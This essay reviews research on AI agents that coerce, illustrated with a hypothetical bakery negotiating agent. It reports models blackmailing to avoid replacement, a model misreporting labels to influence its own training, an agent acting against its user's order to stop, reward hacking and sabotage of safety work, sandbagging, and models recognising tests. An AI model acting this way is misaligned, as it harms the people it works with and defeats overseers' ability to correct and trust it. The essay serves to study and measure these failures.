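In some runs the models called the plan unethical and went ahead anyway, so they weren't simply failing to recognise blackmail. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Another version asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

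Some of the threats were veiled. In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 reasoned that a hint would create pressure and leave room for denial, then wrote to Johnson about "personal considerations" and a seven-minute deadline.

### What changed the result

Later Claude models do much better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never blackmails. The longer technical report of the same name (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training behind the change.

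Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's training hadn't rewarded blackmail but had given the model little guidance on how to behave as an agent with access to tools, because nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations with a user. They think the model treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. The model misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

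They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Refusing, with ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | 1% |
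| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

All the examples in the second row showed the right action, but the model seems to have learned little from them. Choosing examples by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, probably because the preference model also misjudged these situations.

The advice examples were the most efficient. In each one, a user describes a reasonable aim that they could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model helps them think it through. About 3 million tokens of these examples had the same effect as 85 million tokens of refusals with reasoning. Claude's final rewrite fitted each answer to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and leaving this step out removed most of the benefit.

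In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

For a negotiating agent, this suggests training on conversations in which a bakery owner asks whether to threaten a café, and the model explains why not and suggests a better way to get the price. Such conversations might achieve more than a thousand transcripts in which an agent makes no threat and doesn't explain why.

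### How far the change reached

Training close to a test can improve the score without improving much else. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were both trained on situations resembling the blackmail test, so the first perfect score is weak evidence of a general change. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. In the experiments, training on the advice examples also led to better results on a broader automated assessment than training on the refusals.

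In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures outside the original test by running newer models from six developers through simulated jobs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The original test measured whether a model would coerce someone for its own reasons, so a model could pass it and still coerce someone because its user wanted it to.

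Claude models had a different problem. Lynch and colleagues asked them to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time when the instructions said that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train future models not to refuse, but only 3.3 per cent of the time when they said that the "compliant" label would be used that way. This shows that a model with a perfect blackmail score may still deceive people when it thinks the cause is good, although this kind of deception isn't coercion.

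Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures, so their rates are as hard to compare as those from 2025. They also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an autonomous agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent's behavior resembles that of the bakery that posts damaging reviews.

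### Why traits spread

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before. It suggested, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful or malicious answers about half the time. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

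The effect depended on the assistant's apparent motive. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a lesson, training on the same code didn't produce the effect in these tests. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model learned something about the intentions of the assistant that wrote the code.

A common explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and later training selects among them. Making the assistant slightly more malicious may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning a special rule for code. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for this, including experiments in which steering a model along an internal direction for toxic characters made it misbehave on many tasks. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues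 found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without any deliberately bad examples. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about reward hacking (getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task), then trained them on tasks with such loopholes. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the models began to misbehave in other ways at about the time they learned to cheat, and that some tried to sabotage safety work.

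A company that rewards a sales agent for profit and overlooks its threats may therefore find that the agent starts to deceive the company too. Nobody has shown this for threats in particular, but threats are at least as closely related to deception as the security flaws and the cheating were to the behaviour that followed them.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If the spread depends on what the behaviour implies about the model, changing the instructions might prevent it. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The trainer keeps the flawed examples but adds a request for the flaw to each training prompt, then leaves the request out when people use the model. In a bargaining game, the added line might be "use any threat that raises the price". The model can then learn to threaten when told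 to, rather than in general.

Wichers and colleagues tried this with models that learned to cheat on coding tests, rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agree with users' wrong answers in maths, or write insulting replies. In each setting, the right prompt reduced the unwanted behaviour while the models kept most of the useful skill. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better. But small differences in wording mattered. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave".

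An inoculated model can still show the behaviour when a prompt triggers it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculated models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. By analogy, the bargaining agent might make threats if a customer told it "never use a threat to raise the price". The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models.

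Adding good examples can hide a problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful conversation. The model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 25 per cent when it had to fit its answers into a code template. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't remove this effect either.

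*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried inoculation earlier, before the model saw the bad examples. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers 21 per cent of the time instead of 49 on questions similar to the fine-tuning examples, and 17 per cent instead of 41 on others. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others.

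### Good conduct can spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct generalises as bad conduct does. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. On 44 of 53 other tests, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

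In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the improvement came from rewarding good conduct.

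This is encouraging for a trainer who can't write an example for every kind of threat. Rewarding honest dealing in salary talks might also reduce threats over bread. However, SocialRL's bargaining skills carried over best between tasks with a similar structure. The tests here also mostly measured deception, cheating and advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave if it could earn more by threatening someone.

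### When later training rewards the opposite

Trained restraint can survive further training that doesn't oppose it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. That later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, however, so it was an easy test.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a harsher experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and cheating on tests, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules.

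In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model. After 120 steps, the two were about equal. In the other experiment, models trained on coding tasks with loopholes, and training on the constitution didn't prevent them from learning to cheat. Mixing in conversations that rewarded following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

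Low willingness to make threats may only delay the change. Suppose that threatening the café earns the bakery's agent 1.50 a loaf and honest bargaining earns 0.80, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of a threat by e^(1.50 − 0.80), or about 2. An agent that starts by threatening once in 1,000 negotiations will do so about half the time after 10 rounds. An agent that starts at once in a million needs only 10 more rounds. To prevent this, refusal training would have to make threats so rare that none occurred during training, since reinforcement learning can't reward what the agent never tries. Otherwise, the trainer has to make sure that threats earn no more than honest bargaining.

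Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models trained on the constitution also reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34 per cent of its harmful answers. A negotiating agent could easily do the same by describing a threat of bad reviews as a friendly warning. A monitor can look for such reasoning, but in the coding tasks, monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats than of the original model's.

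Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or no reasons, and found little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that reasons matter. The results may differ partly because Anthropic's later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues also gave an odd reason, deriving the rule against harm from loyalty to the United States, and tested only one small model. Explaining the rules may help a model apply them to new situations but not stop it from learning to break them when training rewards that.

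The constitution-trained models kept some restraint after training on the coding loopholes. On written tasks unlike the ones they had practised, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. They lost the most restraint on the tasks where they were rewarded, which for a sales agent would be negotiations.

### Who can change the model

Anyone can run this kind of opposing training on an open-weight model, so the model's refusals protect people mainly from users who don't bother to retrain it. Better initial training seems to help only partly, mostly by limiting how far the bad behavior spreads beyond what the model was retrained to do. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for good traits, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a health test fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 drop for a model that hadn't been through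 reinforcement learning, but its score on a broader test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36. The comparison can't show whether the reward for good traits was responsible, since any long reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

A company that serves a model from its own computers keeps control of the weights, and most users can only send the model messages. Safety then depends on whether the model threatens people on its own initiative or when a user asks. The company can also watch for threats and correct the model. In that setting, a model that could write an effective ransom note but reliably won't may be safe enough.

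But many companies also let customers fine-tune the models they serve. Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on insecure code and poisonous recipes. Fine-tuning a model to make a profit could weaken its restraint as well as give it practice at coercion, so the company has to test each customer's version for threats, not only the original.

### An agent that gives in

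A model can pass the blackmail test by never resisting anyone, because the right response in that test was to accept a legitimate decision by the company. A passing score therefore doesn't show whether the model avoids coercion in particular or gives in to everyone.

Training for good conduct seems to make models somewhat more cautious. In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Refusals didn't explain the improvement, since the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. More refusals could still be a problem, since a bakery, for example, would lose money if its agent refused to name a price.

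An agent with strong principles can also turn against its user. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 discovered that its user was misleading investors and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. The user was in the wrong, but an agent that had misread the documents would have done the same damage to an honest person. In a negotiation, a principled agent might reveal its owner's reservation price because it thought the other side deserved a better deal. Refusing to continue is usually safer than acting against the user.

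To avoid these failures, the trainer can include comparisons in which the better reply is the firmer one.

| Situation | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| The café offers 1.20, and the bakery wants 1.80 | "1.80 or I walk away" | "1.80 or I post false reviews" |
| The café offers 1.20, and another buyer will pay 1.80 | Decline and sell to the other buyer | Accept 1.20 to be agreeable |
| The café threatens to post false reviews unless the price falls | Keep the price and say that the bakery will sue over false reviews | Lower the price |
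| The owner tells the agent to threaten the café | Refuse, and suggest another way to get the price | Make the threat, or secretly warn the café |

The first comparison teaches restraint, but a model trained only on such pairs could learn that the milder reply is always better. The second and third comparisons correct that. The last teaches the agent to refuse its owner openly, without siding with the other party.

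## Testing whether the separation holds

A developer who has filtered a model's training text or trained the model to refuse to make threats still has to find out what changed. Counting threats isn't enough. A model may make none because it lacks the skill, is unwilling to use it, had nothing to gain, or noticed it was being tested. Four tests, run in this order, help distinguish these explanations.

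| Test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with unfamiliar partners | The model kept its cooperative skill |
| Coercion when it would pay but nobody asks for it | The model doesn't coerce on its own initiative |
| Coercion on request | The model won't coerce for a user who asks |
| Coercion after fine-tuning meant to bring it out | The model has lost the ability |

The cooperation test comes first because a useless model can pass the other three. For example, an agent that accepts every price never threatens anyone. The second and third tests measure whether a model is willing to coerce, and only the fourth supports a claim about whether it can. That test relies on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do.

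A model that fails only the last test may still be safe enough if nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. For an open-weight model, the last test matters most.

### Working out selectivity

Suppose a developer trains a bakery's agent to stop making threats. The developer measures cooperation as the share of negotiations with unfamiliar partners that reach the best joint deal, and coercion as the share of simulated cafés that pay extra because of a threat. The developer tests the agent before and after the training, then fine-tunes both versions on the same examples of successful threats and tests them again.

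| Score | Original agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Coercion on request | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Coercion on request, after fine-tuning on threats | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When the agent is simply asked to coerce, the training's selectivity (coercive skill removed per unit of cooperative skill lost) seems excellent, at (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.62 − 0.60) = 22.5. After the fine-tuning, it is only (0.50 − 0.45) / (0.62 − 0.60) = 2.5. The training removed the agent's willingness to make threats but left nearly all of its ability, so a developer who published only the 22.5 would be reporting how often the agent refuses rather than how much skill it lost.

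The original agent needs the same fine-tuning because the examples might also teach it something. If its score had risen to 0.70, the trained agent's 0.45 would indicate a larger loss of ability than it seems to. It would also help to fine-tune a third agent, built from text without any threats, on the same examples. If it also reached 0.45, the examples would be teaching the skill rather than uncovering it. The trained agent might then have lost the skill, but anyone could quickly restore it. Unlearning has the same durability problem.

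Selectivity is very sensitive to error when the cooperative loss is small. With 200 negotiations per version, the standard error of the difference in cooperation is about 0.05, more than twice the measured loss of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 19,000 negotiations per version. If cooperation doesn't fall, the ratio has no meaning. A developer should therefore publish both losses, with their margins of error, beside the ratio.

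### Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

An agent may cooperate well with the partners it trained with and badly with everyone else. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest designed to detect this. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, so the agents differed only in the code around it.

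The agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games on a reality show. The teams practised on public versions of these situations, and the organisers then scored the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. In some, a single copy of the agent joined a group and had to adapt to its existing way of behaving. In others, copies of the agent formed the majority and an outsider joined them, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when the outsider might take advantage of it.

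The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than a simple comparison agent designed to act rationally. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in practice runs, so a developer who tests only with familiar partners may overestimate how much cooperative skill a model has kept. The average is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than Gemma 2.

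In the contest, persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the best agents from the comparison agent, and the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Training against coercion could easily damage both skills, so it helps to report scores for each kind of situation. If an agent still haggles well but now fails in the strike, it may have learned to avoid legitimate pressure along with threats.

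A benchmark must also start with a score high enough to fall. Tewolde and colleagues gave six recent models one-off dilemmas without contracts, reputations or other help, and all six defected throughout. A developer who used those games could not detect a loss of cooperation after an intervention, because the models barely cooperated to begin with. The versions with contracts or mediators are more useful for this purpose.

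A high score can also mislead if the agent cooperates out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests for this with a game in which players pay into a shared pool over several rounds. If the pool misses its target, they all lose their savings with probability p. The test varies p and gives the agent partners with fixed behaviour, so researchers can calculate the best response exactly.

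Suppose each player has 20 dollars and the group reaches its target only if everyone pays 10. If everyone pays, each player keeps 10 dollars. If nobody pays, each player loses everything with probability p, so each can expect to keep 20 × (1 − p) dollars, which is 2 dollars when p is 0.9 and 18 when p is 0.1. The group should pay in the first case but not in the second. An agent that pays in both is generous, but it hasn't shown that it can tell when cooperation is worthwhile.

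Small changes to a test can also affect the results more than the intervention does. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 87 per cent of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw no history of earlier play, 99 per cent when the history length was 1 and 25 per cent when it was 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time at every length. A developer who changed the history length between the tests before and after an intervention could therefore create the appearance of a large loss of cooperation or hide a real one.

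### Coercion that nobody asked for

To test whether an agent coerces on its own initiative, the tester has to make coercion worthwhile without suggesting it. The tester might give the bakery's agent access to a review site and ask it to get a good price from a café that would pay more under threat. The agent should also have an honest alternative, such as another buyer offering a fair price. The tester then counts both threatening messages and harmful actions, since an agent could post a false review without announcing it.

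The absence of a threat shows very little if the threat wouldn't have worked or the agent couldn't have carried it out. Testing one scenario isn't enough either, because some models in Anthropic's blackmail test behaved completely differently when their motive changed.

A clean result is also weak evidence unless it comes from many runs. If an agent threatens someone in 3 per cent of negotiations, 100 runs will contain no threats about one time in twenty, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. The same agent would threaten someone in about 30,000 of a million negotiations.

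### Coercion on request

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first study to measure coercion between AI agents as a separate skill. One agent, the influencer, tried to change the behaviour of another, the target, in five environments:

- The target checked a company's plans against data protection rules.
- The target reviewed computer code that contained a flaw.
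- The target compared a scientific report with the plan its authors had registered in advance.
- The two agents arranged a meeting for their users.
- The two agents worked on AI research and shared a forum, where the influencer tried to change the target's direction.

In the first three environments, the target was an overseer whose rules called for rejection. Six models played the influencer and three played the target in the first four, producing 52,381 usable transcripts. The research environment used a partly different set of models and tested only persuasion. Persuasion there raised by 21.4 percentage points the share of runs in which the target changed direction.

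In the first four environments, the researchers ran trials in which the influencer simply presented its case or negotiated fairly over the meeting. They compared these with trials in which they instructed it to persuade, deceive or coerce. For coercion, they also gave it tools that could harm the target or a named person. The results therefore measure how well agents use power they already have, and don't show whether agents could acquire it.

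The overseers approved about 8 per cent of requests when there was no instruction to influence them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of instruction added to that rate, averaged over the three oversight environments.

| Instruction | Estimate among attempts | Estimate by assigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuade | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coerce | 15.0 | 5.7 |

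The estimate by assigned prompt includes every run in which the influencer received the instruction, even if it refused. It measures what happens when a user gives an agent this instruction, which depends on both the agent's willingness and its ability. The estimate among attempts excludes refusals and runs that broke the other instructions, so it is closer to a measure of ability. For coercion, the gap between 5.7 and 15.0 comes partly from models that refused.

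However, the estimate among attempts kept only a fifth of the coercion runs, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as which models and situations they involved. Smith, Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated an estimate that uses every run. Across the full data, the instruction to coerce raised approvals by 5.9 points and led to a threat in about 62 per cent of runs. If the instruction worked only through threats, each threat added about 5.9 / 0.62 = 9.5 points. The estimate among attempts, recalculated on the full data, was 13.1 points.

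Even 9.5 points is probably too high. A baseline run ended at the overseer's first decision, but an influencer instructed to coerce could continue after a rejection, which gave the overseer more chances to approve. Approvals also rose in runs without a threat. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to about 6 points. To report how much coercive skill an intervention removed, a developer should give the baseline the same number of turns.

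### Who refused and who threatened

The averages combine results from models that behaved very differently. The first three columns below cover the oversight environments, and the last covers scheduling. All figures are from runs in which the instructions called for coercion.

| Influencer | Refused | Made a threat | Won approval | Refused in scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 0% | 4% | 25% |
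| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 71% | 19% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 100% | 13% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1% | 98% | 18% | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very well by the standard of the third test, but its low use of threats doesn't prove that it is bad at coercion. The researchers couldn't calculate the effect of a threat for either Claude model in the oversight environments, because there were almost no threats to study. Either model might be excellent or poor at coercion after fine-tuning.

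Tests should record more than refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 neither refused nor threatened anyone in about three quarters of its runs, yet it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in nearly every run. Threats may therefore have contributed little to some of the approvals that followed them. Approving overseers mentioned the threats or their costs in 71 sentences but never gave them as a reason for approving. The threats may still have had an effect, since an agent's explanation may leave out what influenced it.

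Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate also fell from 95 per cent in the oversight environments to 25 per cent in scheduling, but it still made threats in only four scheduling runs. When instructed to coerce, it got much better results with two of the three targets, probably because it was also instructed not to give up its preferred time. Holding to a position is hard bargaining rather than coercion, so a tester who looked only at who got the better meeting time would have wrongly attributed the improvement to coercion.

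### Skills that are hard to isolate

Agents told to use one kind of influence often used another as well. Those told to persuade were not allowed to invent facts, but 57 per cent of their runs in the oversight environments contained a false claim, as did 42 per cent of the coercion runs, compared with 3.5 per cent at baseline. Runs with a false claim accounted for 62 per cent of the approvals that the persuasion agents won.

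This is also evidence about unprompted deception. Some of the false claims may have been honest mistakes, since the agents later acknowledged making false statements in only about a third of the persuasion runs that contained them. Either way, a developer who tests a model's persuasion before and after an intervention has to check whether its claims are true. Otherwise, training that makes a model more honest could appear to have damaged its cooperative skill.

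The grading adds some uncertainty. Smith, Guo and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, then asked 247 people to check a sample of 300. People agreed with the model about whether a transcript contained a threat 82 per cent of the time, and with each other 77 per cent of the time. They confirmed only 43 per cent of the model's refusal labels, so the true refusal rates may be lower than those in the table. The model may also miss threats that an intervention has made vaguer but not removed.

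### The other side of the table

In the scheduling environment, each assistant's preferred time was inconvenient for the other, and exactly one time suited both. The influencer scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting.

| Instruction | Preferred time | Acceptable time | No meeting | Influencer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
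| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The coercive influencer's average score was slightly higher than the fair one's. But if we score the target in the same way, the two sides get a total of 1 when they agree on either a compromise or one side's preferred time, and 0 when they don't meet. Their average combined score falls from about 1 with the fair influencer to about 0.55 with the coercive one. A cooperation test that scored only the agent's own result would have missed nearly all of this loss. The drop may be overstated, because the coercion runs had a limit of 8 messages instead of 12, and some of the failed negotiations might have ended in agreement with more time.

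The outcome depended heavily on the target. When the influencers were told to coerce, 83 per cent of negotiations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target ended without a meeting, compared with 20 per cent for Gemma 4 and 26 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. The influencers got their preferred time from Claude in 13 per cent of runs and from the other two in more than 70 per cent.

The effect of coercion also depended on the task. Among attempts, coercion had no measurable effect on the data protection reviews but raised approvals by about 30 points in the code and methodology reviews. A coercion score therefore describes a pair of agents in a particular situation. A tester comparing a model before and after an intervention has to keep the same targets and tasks. The targets should include some that give in easily, because if every target resists threats, a skilled blackmailer and a clumsy one will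 both score close to zero.

### Drawing out a hidden skill

The last test is whether a model that makes no threats could learn to make them again with a little help. Researchers have studied the general problem by deliberately hiding skills in models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) describes models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers know the skill is there, they can check whether a method brings it out without the password.

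A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring a hidden skill back completely. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on one hidden skill could also bring back others, even when they had different passwords. If coercion works the same way, the tester may not need a demonstration of every kind of threat. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models would also face a risk, because training on one form of pressure could restore several.

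*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as now the most widely adopted method for eliciting hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who write them. To elicit coercion, a tester could instead use reinforcement learning in a simulated market where threats earn money. This would deliberately create a coercive agent, which would have to stay in the laboratory.

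Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that, despite its positive results with password-locked models, hidden abilities may be harder to elicit from a model that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning. The study's tests also had clear right answers, whereas a tester has to judge a threat by its effect on someone else.

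Another method changes the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this elicited multiple-choice reasoning as well as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models. Because the method involves no further training that might teach the skill, it could help settle whether the model already had it. Nobody has shown that it works for negotiation.

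Failing to elicit an ability is weaker evidence that it is gone than eliciting it is that it remains. If the bakery's agent returns to 0.45 after 50 examples, the ability was clearly still there or very easy to relearn. If it stays at 0.05, the tester may have used poor examples or stopped too soon. A claim that a model has lost the ability should therefore come with a list of the methods tried, the number of examples and the amount of training. It also helps to show that the same methods work on a model with a deliberately hidden skill at coercion.

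### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. It scored above 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore contained information about whether they were in a test, though they may not have acted on it.

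*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model's recognition that it is being tested can bias results in either direction. The model may behave well because it is being watched, or behave badly because it realises that a simulation has no real consequences. Smith, Guo and colleagues mention both possibilities but didn't control for them, so the threat rates they measured could be lower or higher than those in ordinary use.

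Tests can greatly understate how often an agent makes threats if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent never threatens anyone when it recognises a test, and otherwise does so in 20 per cent of negotiations. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate will be 0.1 × 20 = 2 per cent, a tenth of the rate outside tests. Repeating the same test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

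The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. A developer could run the second and third tests with and without such an adjustment, and treat a large difference as a sign that the unadjusted result is unreliable.

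The fine-tuning test is probably less vulnerable, because the training rewards the model for showing the skill. But it measures ability, so it can't replace a failed measurement of willingness. In one case the same paper mentions, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A developer in that position can still report how much coercive ability remains, but has to monitor real negotiations to learn how often the model uses it.

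## How an agent that does not coerce fares in negotiation

A company has a reason to retrain or replace an agent that keeps losing money because it won't threaten anyone, so a model that passes every test can still lose its restraint later. Experiments on negotiating agents haven't directly measured how much restraint hurts an agent's results, but several show how friendliness, firmness and ruthlessness affect them.

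### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, a competition led by MIT researchers. Participants from more than 40 countries, 278 in all, wrote instructions for AI agents, which negotiated with each other 180,098 times. In the final round, the agents haggled over a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The contracts covered several issues, so the sides could trade concessions.

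The researchers had GPT-4.5 read each agent's instructions and score them from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. One of the researchers also rated some of the instructions as a check. The team then estimated

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance

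where β₁ shows how results differ between agents that are equally dominant but not equally warm, and β₂ does the same for dominance.

In the negotiations Vaccaro and colleagues studied, warm agents reached deals more often than cold ones. They also did better for themselves in both the price and the contract negotiations when failed negotiations were included. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, so warmth helped by preventing failed negotiations rather than by winning better terms. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached one less often. In the price negotiations, they still came out ahead overall.

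One agent, called "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. Its instructions told it to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal.

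The combination works because warmth and dominance help at different points. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two, so there was no sign that being warm cancelled the benefit of being dominant. Some made-up numbers show how the benefits can add up:

| Agent | Chance of a deal | Share of the joint gain if there is a deal | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warm nor dominant | 80% | 50% | 40% |
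| Warm | 90% | 48% | 43% |
| Dominant | 72% | 60% | 43% |
| Warm and dominant | 81% | 58% | 47% |

This should reassure developers who worry that an agent must be either timid or nasty. But the contestants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may also have been better at writing instructions in general. The competition also ranked agents partly on how satisfied the other side was, which a company that cares only about price would not do.

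Aggressive bargaining can also succeed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals, which the others often rejected, and still earned the most. Rejection probably does less damage when an agent can make another proposal than when the other side leaves for good.

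### Warm agents can still coerce

The competition shows that an agent can be pleasant and still do well, but not that it can do well without threats, because neither of the two scores records whether an agent made them. A warm agent can still be coercive. For example, a bakery's agent could make a friendly threat by writing to a café, "I'd hate to see bad reviews appear just as your lease comes up, so let's find a price we're both happy with." An agent that writes "1.80 or I walk away" is being cold but not coercive.

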